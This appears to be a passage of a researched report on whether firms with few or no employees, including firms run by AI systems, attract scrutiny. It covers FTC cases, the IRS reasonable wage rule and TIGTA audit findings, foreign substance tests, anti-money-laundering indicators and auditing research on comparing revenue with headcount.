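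Other violations were clearly choices. Gallagher acknowledged that Medvi's first website used before-and-after pictures from around the web with the faces changed. When critics attacked Medvi's use of fake doctors in April 2026, he compared it to advertisers' normal use of stock photographs. More employees would have helped only if one of them had been willing and able to overrule him.

Larger or more conventional companies face similar accusations. The FTC alleges that Hims hid its cancellation button until customers selected an option to "add/remove items from order". Someone had to design that process, so it is hard to blame on a shortage of staff. The FTC also accused NextMed, another seller of weight-loss programs, of using fake reviews and hiding its terms. NextMed settled for $150,000, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Uses Its Consumer Protection Powers to Regulate Sellers of GLP-1s*.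 Like Medvi, the Lithuanian company Kilo grupė has been linked to fake doctors. Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*, reports that journalists found more than 70 invented doctors and health experts in the marketing of diet and health apps, and traced them to the company.

A shared supplier could explain some of the violations better than staffing does. Keeler describes an exhibit in Day's case, a marketing guide in which OpenLoop suggested page layouts and strategies to new storefronts. If many sellers start from the same template, they may well make the same mistakes, whatever their size.

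Thin staffing probably made Medvi slower to notice and respond to problems, but it is a weak explanation for the misleading claims. It also would not alert regulators to a two-person shop that obeyed the rules.

### Selling shops that run themselves

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sued several companies that sell "automated stores". A buyer pays such a company, often tens of thousands of dollars, to set up an online shop on Amazon or a similar marketplace. The buyer owns the shop, and the company promises to run it with the help of AI software.

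| Company | Year of lawsuit | Cost to buyers, according to the FTC | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automators | 2023 | about $22 million | High returns from stores that used AI to ensure success |
| FBA Machine | 2024 | more than $15.9 million | Guaranteed income from stores with AI-powered software |
| Ascend Ecom | 2024 | at least $25 million | Thousands of dollars a month in passive income, with the help of AI |

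In each case, the FTC's main allegation was that the company had made false promises about earnings. According to the agency, most of Automators' customers didn't make back what they had invested. The companies used AI as a selling point, but the FTC objected to the unmet promises, not to the use of software to run the shops. If the stores had earned what the companies promised, that charge would have had no basis. The people behind Automators settled in 2024 and accepted a ban on selling business opportunities.

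Each buyer owned a business that had no employees of its own, and somebody else made its daily decisions, supposedly with AI. The FTC treated the buyers as victims and didn't question whether their shops should exist. Amazon and Walmart, however, regularly suspended Automators' stores for breaking marketplace rules, according to the FTC.

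## Does a missing payroll draw attention from tax authorities?

In the United States, a missing payroll officially draws attention in one case, when an S corporation makes a profit but reports no wages for the owner who works in it. The IRS treats this as a sign of unpaid payroll tax and has filters to find it, but so many companies do this that the IRS follows up on very few of them. In 2021 Treasury auditors reported that almost half of S corporations declared no pay for their officers, and that the IRS examined the issue on about one return in a thousand. Several other countries have written tests that mention staff directly, mostly to catch false invoices or profits that companies have moved abroad.

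### The reasonable wage rule

The owners of an S corporation pay the income tax on its profits. An owner who also works there can take money out as wages or as distributions, which are payments of profit to shareholders. Payroll tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare, applies only to the wages. An owner who did all the work and took only distributions would therefore pay no payroll tax.

To prevent this, the IRS requires an S corporation to pay a reasonable wage for the owner's work before it makes distributions. If the company doesn't, the IRS can reclassify distributions as wages and collect the tax. The IRS's *Wage Compensation for S Corporation Officers* adds that companies shouldn't disguise an officer's pay as loans or payments of personal expenses. The IRS has held this position since a 1974 ruling about two shareholders who worked for a company that paid them dividends but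 no salary (Nitti, 2011).

Suppose a company with one owner makes $200,000 before it pays her anything, and a reasonable wage for her work is $80,000. At 2026 rates, the company and the owner each owe 7.65% of her wages in payroll tax.

| | Everything as distributions | $80,000 as wages |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $0 | $80,000 |
| Company's payroll tax | $0 | $6,120 |
| Owner's payroll tax | $0 | $6,120 |
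| Profit left to distribute | $200,000 | $113,880 |
| Total payroll tax | $0 | $12,240 |

The owner pays income tax on nearly the same amount either way, so skipping the wage saves her and the company close to $12,240 a year. The IRS could demand that amount, plus interest and penalties. A sole proprietor with the same profit would owe about $28,200 in self-employment tax, the equivalent for people who work for themselves. An owner who follows the rule still pays much less than that, which is one reason people choose this kind of company.

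To decide whether an owner's wage is reasonable, the IRS considers the owner's training, duties and hours, and what similar businesses pay for the same work. It sets no fixed minimum. In *David E. Watson, PC v. United States* (2012), an accountant had paid himself $24,000 a year while taking about $200,000 in distributions in one of the disputed years. An appeals court upheld a finding that a reasonable wage was $91,044.

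The government can challenge a wage of zero more easily than a low one. Law professor Leslie Book writes in Procedurally Taxing's *TIGTA Report Highlights Major Compliance Issues When Businesses Fail to Pay Salaries* that the government could fairly easily prove that some pay was due, though going to court takes a lot of work.

### Businesses that the rule leaves out

The rule matters mainly for S corporations because of how the US taxes other forms of business. The comparison below draws on *Tax Gap* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

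| Business form | What payroll or self-employment tax applies to | Does skipping the owner's wage save that tax? |
|---|---|---|
| Sole proprietorship | All net income | No |
| Partnership | A general partner's full share of net income | No |
| S corporation | Wages | Yes |
| C corporation (taxed separately from its owners) | Wages | Yes, but the company and the owner both pay income tax on distributed profit |

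Most nonemployer businesses are sole proprietorships. Their owners owe self-employment tax on the profit whether or not they call any of it a wage, so the IRS has nothing to gain by asking about missing payroll. The same is true of an LLC with a single human owner, unless the owner chooses to have it taxed as a corporation. In a partnership, limited partners are exempt from the tax on their share of the profit, but courts have disagreed about whether this exemption covers limited partners who work in the business.

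With C corporations, the IRS has traditionally had the opposite complaint, that owners' salaries were too high. Book explains that owners used to pay themselves so much that the company had little profit left to distribute as taxable dividends.

An AI-run firm with no human owner could not be an S corporation, because the shareholders must be individuals, estates, or certain trusts and tax-exempt organizations, not partnerships or other corporations. Bayern's proposed pair of LLCs that own each other would therefore fall outside the one US tax rule that makes missing pay a warning sign. A firm whose owner is neither a US citizen nor a US resident would also fall outside it.

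### What the Treasury's auditors found

The best evidence on how often the IRS acts on the sign is TIGTA's *Efforts to Address the Compliance Risk of Underreporting of S Corporation Officers’* (2021). TIGTA is the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, whose staff audit the IRS. They found that:

- 49.5% of S corporations reported no officer's compensation.
- Over three tax years, 4.4 million returns, or 30% of the total, came from companies that had one shareholder and reported no officer's compensation.
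- The IRS examined 31,691 of almost 14.8 million S corporation returns in the field over three years, or 0.2%. In a field examination, an IRS employee goes through the company's records, usually in person.
- The IRS examined officer's compensation in particular at an average rate of about 0.1%, even including cases handled by its payroll tax specialists.

Many of the companies without officer's compensation were probably doing nothing wrong, because a company owed no wage if it made no payments to its owner or if the owner did no real work for it. To find clearer cases, TIGTA also searched three years of returns for companies with one shareholder, profits above $100,000 and no officer's compensation. It found 266,095 that the IRS had not selected for a field examination.

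Together these companies made $108 billion in profit, or about $406,000 per return, and their owners took $69 billion of it as distributions. TIGTA estimated that the companies should have reported nearly $25 billion in pay, and that they and their owners may have avoided about $3.3 billion in payroll tax. That is around $12,400 per return, close to the saving in the example above. At least 219,600 of the returns came from industries that evidently require someone to do the work, such as construction, law, dentistry and restaurants.

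TIGTA found these returns by searching tax data the IRS already had. Profitable companies that report no officer pay are therefore easy to identify but difficult to examine.

Even examiners reviewing a company's records often seem to have overlooked the missing pay. TIGTA reviewed 3,172 completed examinations of companies that had one shareholder, no officer's compensation and at least $250,000 in gross receipts, which the IRS considers high risk. In 1,406 of them, or 44.3%, it found no sign that anyone had considered the issue.

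That percentage may be too high. The IRS reviewed 20 of these cases and found that in six the owner had received and reported a wage. The companies had probably entered the wage on a different line of their returns, such as general salaries. The IRS also told TIGTA that some examiners consider officers' pay, find nothing wrong and don't record that they looked. TIGTA couldn't check this because it didn't get the case files.

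The audit also found 151 S corporations that had repeatedly told the IRS they had foreign shareholders living abroad, which S corporations aren't allowed to have. This error should have been easier to notice. The IRS agreed to write to the companies after TIGTA pointed them out.

### How the IRS chooses returns, and why it disagreed

Most field examinations start with a computer score that estimates how much an examination would change the tax due. IRS employees then read the selected returns and list the issues to examine. They listed officer's compensation as an issue for 2,442 of 17,059 S corporation returns (14%). TIGTA thought this was too low, since about 30% of all S corporation returns came from companies with one shareholder and no officer's compensation.

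The IRS's payroll tax specialists use filters, first developed for a 2009 project, to pick out S corporations with no officer's compensation. Large receipts and distributions to the owner make a case more promising. The specialists examined the issue 12,362 times in three years, with an average result of $17,726 per return, so the filters find unpaid tax. But the number of cases fell from 4,406 in the first year to 3,558 in the third.

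In August 2020 the IRS began another national project on missing pay for officers. By the time of the audit, it had assigned only 269 returns for examination, and the staff running the project didn't know that the payroll tax specialists already had a program for the same problem. The IRS has apparently not published the project's results.

The IRS rejected three of TIGTA's five recommendations, including the ones that would have given officer's pay more weight when staff choose what to examine. It had several reasons:

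- It considered 14% about right, because an earlier Treasury study had found that less than 9% of S corporations issued no wage statement to their shareholders.
- It said that its staff already had training in spotting low pay, and that a fixed threshold might make them pass over more serious problems on the same return.
- It worried that sending reminder letters could backfire. A 1978 law protects some employers from back payroll taxes if they had a reasonable basis for what they did, and a company might use such a letter to claim that protection.

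The first reason is weak for firms without staff. The 9% seems to come from a count of 371,000 S corporations that had labor costs in 2013 but issued no wage statements. A company with no labor costs wouldn't be in that count, however much profit it made. TIGTA also objected that the data were old and asked the IRS to make its own estimate. The second reason is more persuasive, because examiners have limited time and a company may owe far more tax on hidden sales than on its owner's wages.

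Better software might change how the IRS chooses issues to examine. In a fiscal 2018 pilot on individual tax returns, a program called the issue recommender compared similar returns and looked for unusual relationships between their figures. Fewer examinations ended without a change when the program chose the issues than when staff did. The IRS hadn't yet tried it on S corporations. Such a program might well flag a company with high profit and no wages, but someone would still have to find out why the company paid none.

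### Fewer examinations since the audit

The IRS now examines even fewer S corporations than it did then. Field staff finished 4,265 examinations of their returns in fiscal 2025, according to the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*, compared with 9,556 in fiscal 2019. For tax year 2021, the latest for which the normal time limit has passed, the IRS examined about 0.1% of S corporation returns. For each of the next two years, it has so far examined less than 0.05%, though that share will rise as it opens more cases.

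Almost half of the completed examinations for 2021 ended with no change to the return. The IRS doesn't say how many of them dealt with officers' pay, but it spends much of its limited examining time on companies whose returns it ends up accepting.

Staff cuts explain part of the recent decline. About a third of revenue agents, who examine businesses, left the IRS between January 2025 and January 2026, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026). Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* reports that the division for small businesses and self-employed people lost 39% of its staff. That division also opened no new examinations from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September, because it didn't know what resources it would have, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026).

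Automatic checks can't detect a missing payroll. The IRS compares tax returns with forms from employers, banks and other third parties, and it collected $3.9 billion this way in fiscal 2025. But a company that pays no wages sends no wage form, so the IRS has nothing to compare with the owner's return.

### When software does the work

The reasonable wage rule concerns owners who work without pay, and doesn't require a company to have workers. To decide how much of an owner's income should be wages, the IRS looks at whether the company's receipts come from the owner's own services, the services of other employees, or capital and equipment. Payments to the owner count as wages only to the extent that the receipts come from the owner's own work, which includes managing the other employees, the capital and the equipment.

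If software earns a company's money, that income would presumably count mostly as coming from capital and equipment. Suppose the owner spends five hours a week supervising an AI system that runs an online shop, and a manager would charge $100 an hour for the same work. A reasonable wage would be about $26,000 a year, whether the shop made $200,000 or $2 million. If the owner did nothing, the company might owe her no wage.

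The IRS's explanation doesn't mention software, and some cases would be hard to settle. For example, an owner might have spent two years writing a program that now earns money with no further work from her. An examiner might treat the program as capital, or might argue that the income is pay for her earlier services.

TIGTA's estimate of unpaid wages would be especially unreliable for highly automated firms. Its auditors took S corporations that did report officer's pay, grouped them by industry and profit, and assumed that owners in the same group deserved similar pay. This works reasonably well for dentists, whose profit depends on the hours they spend with patients. It would overstate the wage due at a highly automated firm, where profit can grow while the owner works fewer hours. A search for underpaid owners would therefore flag some highly automated firms that owed little or no extra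 tax.

To settle such a case, an examiner has to ask who does the work. This is the closest any US tax rule comes to the question that matters for an AI-run firm, and the best support so far for the staffing argument. Larger companies may already have given a partial answer, because S corporations with receipts of $500,000 or more report the share of time each officer devotes to the business, as the Journal of Accountancy explains. But the form is meant to support a deduction for officers' pay, so it is less likely to help when a company has paid its officers nothing.

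A truthful answer to the examiner's question might reveal that an AI system ran the firm. The owner would have a strong incentive to say that the system made the decisions, because the less she did herself, the smaller the wage the company owed her. (She might instead owe a separate 3.8% tax on investment income if her income was high enough.) But her answer would explain the missing wage, and the examiner could then close the case. No tax rule would require anyone to investigate how the AI system ran the firm, and federal law, with some exceptions, forbids the IRS to share what it learns from a taxpayer's return.

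An owner who said that she made the decisions herself would owe a larger wage. The examiner might check her emails and calendars to decide how many hours she worked, but would have little reason to check whether she had merely approved an AI system's recommendations, because that time also counts as work.

### Countries that test for staff directly

Several tax rules and proposals outside the United States explicitly mention personnel. They differ in how they treat outsourced staff, which matters because a highly automated firm often relies on other firms for work its software can't do.

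| Test | What it looks for | Do outsourced staff count? | Consequence of failing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, Article 69-B | "Assets, personnel, infrastructure or material capacity" to supply what the firm invoices | They can, because the firm may have the capacity "directly or indirectly" | Invoices lose their effect for tax | In force |
| EU, "Unshell" proposal | Premises, an active bank account, and a qualified local director or mainly local employees | No, and outsourcing management helped trigger the test | Loss of tax benefits | Withdrawn |
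| Economic substance law, Cayman Islands | An "adequate" number of full-time employees or other qualified personnel in the islands | Yes, if they work in the islands and the company supervises them | Fines, then possible removal from the company register | In force |
| Global minimum tax | Payroll costs, part of which reduce the profit that the tax covers | Some contractors and agency workers do, but a supplier's own employees don't | A higher tax bill | In force in many countries |

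Mexico's rule is the closest to the staffing argument. It targets companies that sell invoices for work nobody did, which customers then use to claim false deductions. If the tax authority finds that a firm has issued invoices without the means to supply what they describe, it presumes that the transactions never happened. The process has four steps:

1. The authority notifies the firm and publishes its name.
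2. The firm has 15 working days to show that it could supply the goods or services.
3. If it fails, the authority adds it to a final public list, and its invoices no longer support anybody's tax deductions.
4. Its customers have 30 working days to prove that they received what they paid for, or to correct their own returns.

The fourth step gives customers a reason to check their suppliers before they buy. A Mexican company that hires a consulting firm with no consultants could lose its tax deduction years later, so it may ask who will do the work. Few of the other checks discussed so far give customers a reason to care about a seller's staff.

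Yet a firm without employees can still pass the test if its other resources explain its sales. A software company could present its code, server rental contracts and customer login records as evidence. A firm that billed for bricklaying would need to show who did the work. A 2021 reform made it harder to use outsourced staff by banning most labor subcontracting and allowing only specialized services from registered providers. But none of this evidence would show whether a person or an AI system decided what the firm sold.

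Article 69-B is part of Mexico's federal tax code, the Cámara de Diputados' *Código Fiscal de la Federación* (1981), which Congress last amended in April 2026. A separate reform in November 2025 added another procedure against false invoices. According to CEFP, a research office of the lower house, the version first proposed gave customers 30 days to correct their taxes or temporarily lose the digital certificate they need to issue invoices. The proposal also set prison terms of two to nine years for people who issued, sold or bought false invoices. These penalties apply only to false invoices, so a firm without staff that really delivers what it sells has not committed the offense.

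The European Commission's Unshell proposal of 2021 would have looked for shell companies that people used to reduce their taxes. A company would have had to report on its resources if it met three conditions:

- More than 75% of its revenue over the previous two years was mainly passive income, such as interest, dividends and royalties.
- Most of its activity crossed borders, with 60% as the usual threshold.
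- It had outsourced both its daily administration and its decisions on important matters.

If a company then lacked suitable premises, a bank account or people, it would have been presumed to be a shell, though it could have tried to prove otherwise. Its home country could have refused it the certificate it needed to claim lower taxes under treaties. One qualified director living close enough to do the job would have met the requirement for people, so the company wouldn't have needed any ordinary employees.

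The third condition covered outsourcing decisions as well as work. It is unclear whether a company that left its decisions to an AI system would have counted as outsourcing them, particularly if it owned the software. The question is now moot, because EU finance ministers stopped work on the proposal in June 2025 and the Commission withdrew it. Ministers thought it overlapped too much with existing rules on reporting tax schemes.

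Economic substance laws have lasted longer. The Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands, Jersey and other places with low or no corporate tax adopted them around 2019, under pressure from the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The laws cover certain activities, including banking, shipping, fund management and earning income from intellectual property. A company in one of these fields must do its main income-earning work locally and have spending, premises and personnel there that are adequate for its income.

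"Adequate" is not defined by a fixed number, so the authorities can accept a very small staff. In the Cayman Islands, a company that fails the test can be fined about $12,000 in the first year and about $122,000 if it fails again the next year. The authorities there also notify the tax authorities in the countries where its owners are based. A company that holds software rights offshore and has nobody on the islands could fail this test, even if its software did all the work. However, it could meet the personnel requirement by hiring a local firm to do that work under its supervision. A country may also drop such a law when it no longer needs it, as the United Arab Emirates did for financial years after 2022 because it was introducing a corporate tax.

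The global minimum tax is the mildest approach. The OECD designed it to make multinational groups with at least €750 million in yearly revenue pay at least 15% tax in each country where they operate. Before calculating any extra tax, a group subtracts from its profit a percentage of its local payroll and of its tangible assets, such as buildings and machines. The payroll percentage is 9.4% in 2026 and will fall to 5% by 2033. Payroll includes independent contractors who work under the group's direction, but not the employees of an outside firm that sells the group a service.

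Suppose a group makes €100 million in a country where it pays 5% tax, so it owes another 10% on the profit left after the allowance. With a local payroll of €20 million and no tangible assets, it subtracts €1.88 million from its profit and owes €9.81 million. With the same profit but no payroll, it would owe €10 million, about €188,000 more. The group would calculate this extra tax on its own return, whether or not anyone suspected it of anything. Since January 2026, an international agreement has largely exempted groups with a US parent from the tax, although they still pay the minimum taxes that individual countries charge on profits made there.

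## Does high revenue per employee make banks and auditors suspicious?

High revenue per employee alone rarely makes a bank or an auditor suspicious. They pay more attention to figures that contradict each other, such as forty claimed employees but no wages, and to sudden changes, such as revenue that jumps while headcount stays flat. A company that has always had two employees, and tells its bank so, shows neither pattern.

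### International guidance on money laundering

The clearest official warning about small staffs concerns companies that trade goods. It comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of the government offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious activity. Their list of risk indicators, *Trade-Based Money Laundering* (2021), covers criminals who use trade to move money. For example, a drug trafficker's company might pay an accomplice abroad $2 million for goods worth $1 million, using the invoice to make the extra $1 million look like payment for goods.

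Two of the indicators involve staff:

- A trading company has very few staff for the volume of goods it trades.
- Its account lacks regular payroll payments in line with the number of employees it says it has.

Staff numbers matter in trade because somebody has to inspect, store and ship real goods. If two people claim to import 40,000 tons of steel a year, the steel may not exist, or they may be honest traders who pay a warehouse and a freight company to handle it. A software company trades no goods, so this indicator doesn't apply to it.

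The payroll indicator detects false or doubtful statements about employees. A company that pays no wages would match it if it claimed 40 employees, but not if it claimed none. A company that leases its whole workforce might match it by mistake, because it pays the leasing firm rather than the workers.

FATF and the Egmont Group warn that a single indicator may not justify suspicion, though it could prompt further monitoring. They tell banks to consider everything they know about the customer. They also note that banks can't observe every indicator, because some require customs data or other outside records. Payroll can also be hard to see, since a company may pay wages from an account at another bank.

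Small companies could match several indicators at once, which strengthens the staffing argument. The list also includes trading companies that operate from a home without commercial space, and new ones that immediately trade in large volumes. Someone who runs an import business from home might match both of these and the staff indicator within a year. FATF and the Egmont Group write that several indicators together could also warrant a closer look. But the home-address indicator applies only if the company has no reasonable explanation, and an importer who uses an outside warehouse has one.

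An older list, in the FATF–Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), comes closer to treating a lack of staff as suspicious in itself. It gives "No personnel (or only a single person as a staff member)" as an indicator of a shell company. Every one-person company matches this indicator, regardless of its revenue or any change in headcount. The report also defines a shell company partly by its lack of employees.

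The same list includes paying no taxes, having no physical presence and doing no real business. A one-person software company that has paying customers and files its tax returns would match the staffing indicator and perhaps, for lack of an office, the one for physical presence, but not the others.

The 2018 list draws on 106 case studies that governments submitted and on discussions with investigators and companies. The cases involved people who hid who owned a company. They can show that companies with hidden owners often lack staff, but not how many honest companies also lack staff. The United States alone has about 30 million businesses without employees.

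### How a US bank checks a company

US guidance on shell companies doesn't mention small staffs. FinCEN's *Potential Money Laundering Risks Related to Shell Companies* (2006) lists features that banks repeatedly mentioned when they reported shell companies to the government. They include payments with no stated purpose, several businesses at one address, and a company that sends money to an unusually large number of recipients. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the regulators' joint body for bank examination, has a similar list in *Appendix F* of its manual for examiners, which doesn't include headcount or payroll either.

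A two-person company with $10 million in software sales would not fit FinCEN's description of a shell company, even if both people worked from home, because it produces something of economic value. FinCEN also says that most shell companies have legitimate purposes and that it isn't encouraging banks to turn them away.

Visible staff are weak evidence of a real business. FinCEN describes service packages that give a shell company a street address, a receptionist and an office staffed during business hours.

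Banks look mainly at whether a customer's transactions fit the business it described. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* explains how this works under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the main US law against money laundering:

1. When a company opens an account, the bank learns what the business does and who owns it. Federal rules require the names of people who own 25% or more of most companies, however risky or safe the customer seems. They also require the name of one person who manages the company.
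2. The bank uses this information to build a risk profile, which includes the transactions it expects to see.
3. It compares the account's activity with those expectations.
4. If the two don't match, the bank looks for an explanation. It may then update the profile, ask the customer for more information or report the activity to FinCEN.

Suppose the shop that sells $40 desk lamps tells its bank that it expects to sell 1,000 a month. Each month, about $38,500 should come in after the payment processor's fees, and about $18,000 should go out to the supplier and $12,000 for advertising.

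If sales grow tenfold, the sudden change may lead the bank to review the account. Payments to the supplier should also grow, from $18,000 to about $180,000. If they do, the bank has good reason to believe that the shop is selling more lamps. If they stay at $18,000, the bank might ask what customers are paying for. The bank doesn't need to know how many people work at the shop in either case, and an AI system could have chosen the lamps without changing any of these payments.

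For riskier customers, FFIEC suggests that banks consider asking for more information, including financial statements, total sales, expected transaction volume, and details of major customers and suppliers. Headcount isn't on the list. A bank may still ask about it, and financial statements may show that the company pays no wages. But FFIEC tells examiners that no single indicator necessarily makes a customer high risk. FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* adds that US rules generally don't require extra checks on any particular type of customer, although some kinds of account, such as those of foreign banks, have their own rules.

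The warning signs in the FFIEC manual include a shop whose cash deposits look very different from those of similar shops nearby, and a customer who receives large, frequent deposits from online payment systems but has no apparent online business. A highly automated shop with a working website would have an obvious explanation for the online payments.

FinCEN's June 2026 advisory on unlawful hiring lists 18 red flags for banks, but it focuses on identity theft and payroll fraud, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Issues Advisory on Employment of Non-Work Authorized Populations*.

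### Comparing revenue growth with headcount

Auditors have a stronger reason than banks to look at headcount, because they have to consider whether a company has invented some of its revenue. Under US auditing standards, they are supposed to look for unusual or unexpected relationships between figures. The Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing best practices* recommends doing this by checking reported revenue against nonfinancial measures such as headcount, floor space or the number of products sold. Inventing a factory or a hundred employees is harder than adding a false sale to the accounts.

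Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman (2009), in *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*, tested whether nonfinancial measures could help detect fraud. They took companies that the SEC had charged with reporting false revenue in at least one annual report and paired each with a competitor that had not committed fraud. They then measured both companies' growth from the year before the fraud to its first year.

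The headcount comparison covered 110 companies that committed fraud between 1994 and 2002 and 110 that didn't, according to NC State's *Failing The Sniff Test*. On average, revenue growth exceeded employee growth by about 20 percentage points at the fraudulent companies and about 4 points at the others. The researchers also compared revenue with industry-specific measures, such as a retailer's number of shops, at 50 fraudulent companies and 50 others. The gap between financial and nonfinancial growth remained a significant sign of fraud after they accounted for other known warning signs.

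The measure depends on growth, so it can give results that look odd beside revenue per employee. The companies below are invented.

| | Company with 200 employees | Company with 2 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $50 million | $10 million |
| Revenue this year | $65 million | $10.4 million |
| Revenue growth | 30% | 4% |
| Employees this year | 210 | 2 |
| Employee growth | 5% | 0% |
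| Gap | 25 points | 4 points |
| Revenue per employee this year | about $310,000 | $5.2 million |

The smaller company has almost 17 times the larger company's revenue per employee, but its gap equals the average for honest companies. The larger company's gap is above the average for fraudulent companies.

The measure can be erratic for very small companies. A founder who hires a first employee may double the headcount, so the gap would be negative even if revenue grew by 90%. If a company has no employees in the first year, the gap is undefined, because calculating the percentage change in headcount would require dividing by zero.

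In *Pay attention to nonfinancial measures when performing audits* (Meyer, 2015), Brazel said that a gap of around 10% was nothing to worry about, while one of 20% or more deserved a look but might not be fraud. He estimated that about half of auditors then used nonfinancial measures in some way.

### Headcount in the F-score

A larger study found a much weaker effect. In *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011) used accounting data and SEC enforcement cases to build the F-score, a fraud-risk score for listed companies. They read 2,190 enforcement releases from 1982 to 2005 and identified 676 companies that had misstated their accounts.

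The version of the score that includes headcount uses nine variables. One of them is the abnormal change in employees:

abnormal change in employees = percentage change in employees − percentage change in total assets

Dechow and colleagues expected this figure to be unusually low at companies that misstated their accounts, for two reasons. Managers who want to hide poor results may cut staff, because lower wage costs raise profit immediately. They may also overstate assets, for example by recording stock that doesn't exist and so needs no workers.

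The formula compares headcount with assets, not revenue. If a company's revenue doubles while its assets and staff stay the same, this variable is zero.

The researchers estimated a coefficient of −0.150 for the variable. Suppose a company's assets double from $50 million to $100 million while its staff stays at 200:

1. Employees change by 0% and assets by 100%, so the abnormal change is −100%, or −1.
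2. Multiplying −1 by −0.150 gives 0.150, which the model adds to the logarithm of the odds of a misstatement.
3. The odds themselves are multiplied by e^0.150, or about 1.16.

The odds therefore rise by 16% if the other eight variables stay the same. About 0.37% of company-years in the data behind this version involved a known misstatement, so the risk for a company starting at that average would rise to about 0.42%.

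Other changes have larger effects. The multipliers below follow from the coefficients in the same version of the model.

| Difference, with the other variables unchanged | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Assets double and staff stay flat | 1.16 |
| Sales double, not counting any rise in customers' unpaid bills | 1.17 |
| The company leases some of its property or equipment under operating leases | 1.52 |
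| Customers' unpaid bills rise by 20% of the company's average assets | 1.63 |
| The company issues shares or debt | 2.67 |

In practice, when a company's assets double, other variables usually change too. If the growth consists of unpaid bills, for instance, the total score rises much more, but mostly because of the unpaid bills.

The F-score is the probability implied by the combined odds, divided by the average probability for all companies, so a score of 1 means average risk. In the paper's example, Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, scored 2.76 for the year 2000 on a simpler version that leaves out headcount.

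Headcount adds little to the score's accuracy. About 51% of misstatements fell in the riskiest fifth of company-years under both the version with headcount and the simpler version. With a cutoff of 1, the version with headcount caught 68% of misstatements but also flagged 36% of the other company-years. Because known misstatements are rare, fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged company-years contained one.

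The headcount effect also depends on which variables and companies the model includes. When Dechow and colleagues added stock-market data, the coefficient shrank to −0.121 and was no longer statistically significant. The headcount variable dropped out of the simpler versions of the model when they limited those versions to companies with stock-market data.

Comparing each company with its own earlier years gave even less support. In the years before a misstatement, employee growth lagged asset growth by an average of 33 percentage points. During the misstatement, the lag shrank to 13 points, though the researchers had predicted it would widen. They suggest that assets may have grown especially fast in the earlier years. Someone watching for a gap between asset and employee growth might therefore have become suspicious too early, or become less suspicious just as the misstatement began.

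Some lag is also normal. Across all the listed companies in the data, employee growth averaged about 9 points less than asset growth.

The model can only learn about misstatements from companies that the SEC caught. The SEC often starts investigating because of an anonymous tip, a news report or a company's own correction of its accounts, though it also reviews the accounts of about a third of listed companies each year. Companies that misstated their accounts without getting caught count as honest in the data. If a small staff helped some of them avoid whistleblowers, the data wouldn't show it.

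### A comparison with other benchmarks

In a later study with Qiyang Lian of the University of Missouri-Kansas City, Brazel and Jones found a better warning sign than headcount. They surveyed 30 auditors about the benchmarks they used, then tested those benchmarks on 429 fraud cases that the SEC documented between 1994 and 2014, according to NC State's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud*. They also checked how often each benchmark flagged companies that hadn't committed fraud.

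The best indicator was how much faster a company's revenue grew than its industry's. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* puts the average difference at 17.2% for fraudulent companies and 4.8% for the others. The gap between revenue growth and employee growth was also a significant indicator. The summary puts this gap at 3.7% but doesn't explain which companies were compared, so the figure isn't comparable to the 20 points in the 2009 study.

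Auditors mostly relied on weaker checks. The two most common were comparing a company's figures with the previous year's and comparing different figures within the same accounts. Neither was a good indicator of fraud, and in some years they didn't work at all. Only 12 of the 30 auditors surveyed (40%) used industry data in their early checks.

Comparing a firm with its industry can also explain growth that would otherwise look suspicious. Non-bank trading firms increased their combined revenue by 45% in 2025. A trading firm that grew by 50% that year would be only 5 percentage points above its industry, although its revenue would probably have grown much faster than its staff. A two-person company that grew at the same rate as its competitors would also pass this check.

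The researchers found that some companies committed fraud when revenue fell across their whole industry, apparently to hide that theirs had fallen too. Such a company could report flat revenue and flat headcount, so comparing the two would not reveal the fraud, but comparing its revenue with the rest of the industry's might.

### A high ratio or a sudden change

Three invented companies illustrate the difference between a high ratio and a sudden change. A software company has one owner, who does all the work, and steady sales of $5 million a year. A manufacturer has 100 employees, and its revenue and assets have both risen 30% in a year without any hiring. An importer claims 40 employees but pays no wages, and its sales are steady.

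| Warning sign | Software company | Manufacturer | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No staff, or only one person (2018 shell company list) | Yes | No | Not by its own account |
| Too few staff for the goods traded (2021 list) | No, because it trades no goods | No | Yes, if the 40 employees don't exist |
| Payroll doesn't match the claimed staff (2021 list) | No | No | Yes |
| Revenue grows much faster than staff (2009 study) | No | Yes, by 30 points | No |
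| Assets grow faster than staff (F-score) | No | Yes, but the odds rise by only 5% | No |

The software company has by far the highest revenue per employee, but it matches only the 2018 indicator, which does not involve revenue. Under some tax rules, such as Mexico's, tax authorities check whether a firm has the capacity to supply what it sells, but the firm can show this with evidence other than staff.

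These tools would be more likely to flag a highly automated firm that grows quickly. If the reported figures for Midjourney are right, its revenue grew by 150% while its headcount stayed at about 40. An auditor using the 2009 study's measure would have wanted an explanation, and growth in paying subscribers could have been one.

An established company that replaced staff with AI could look even more suspicious. If it halved its workforce while revenue rose 10%, the gap would be 60 percentage points, three times the average for the fraudulent companies. Brazel and colleagues wrote that it was improbable for Del Global Technologies to double its profits while laying off workers. That reasoning is weaker if software can take over much of the work.

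None of the three studies covers fraud cases after 2014, so they can't show whether headcount still separates fraudulent companies from honest ones when many honest companies use current AI tools to grow without hiring. If such companies became common, auditors would see more false alarms and might give the measure less weight.

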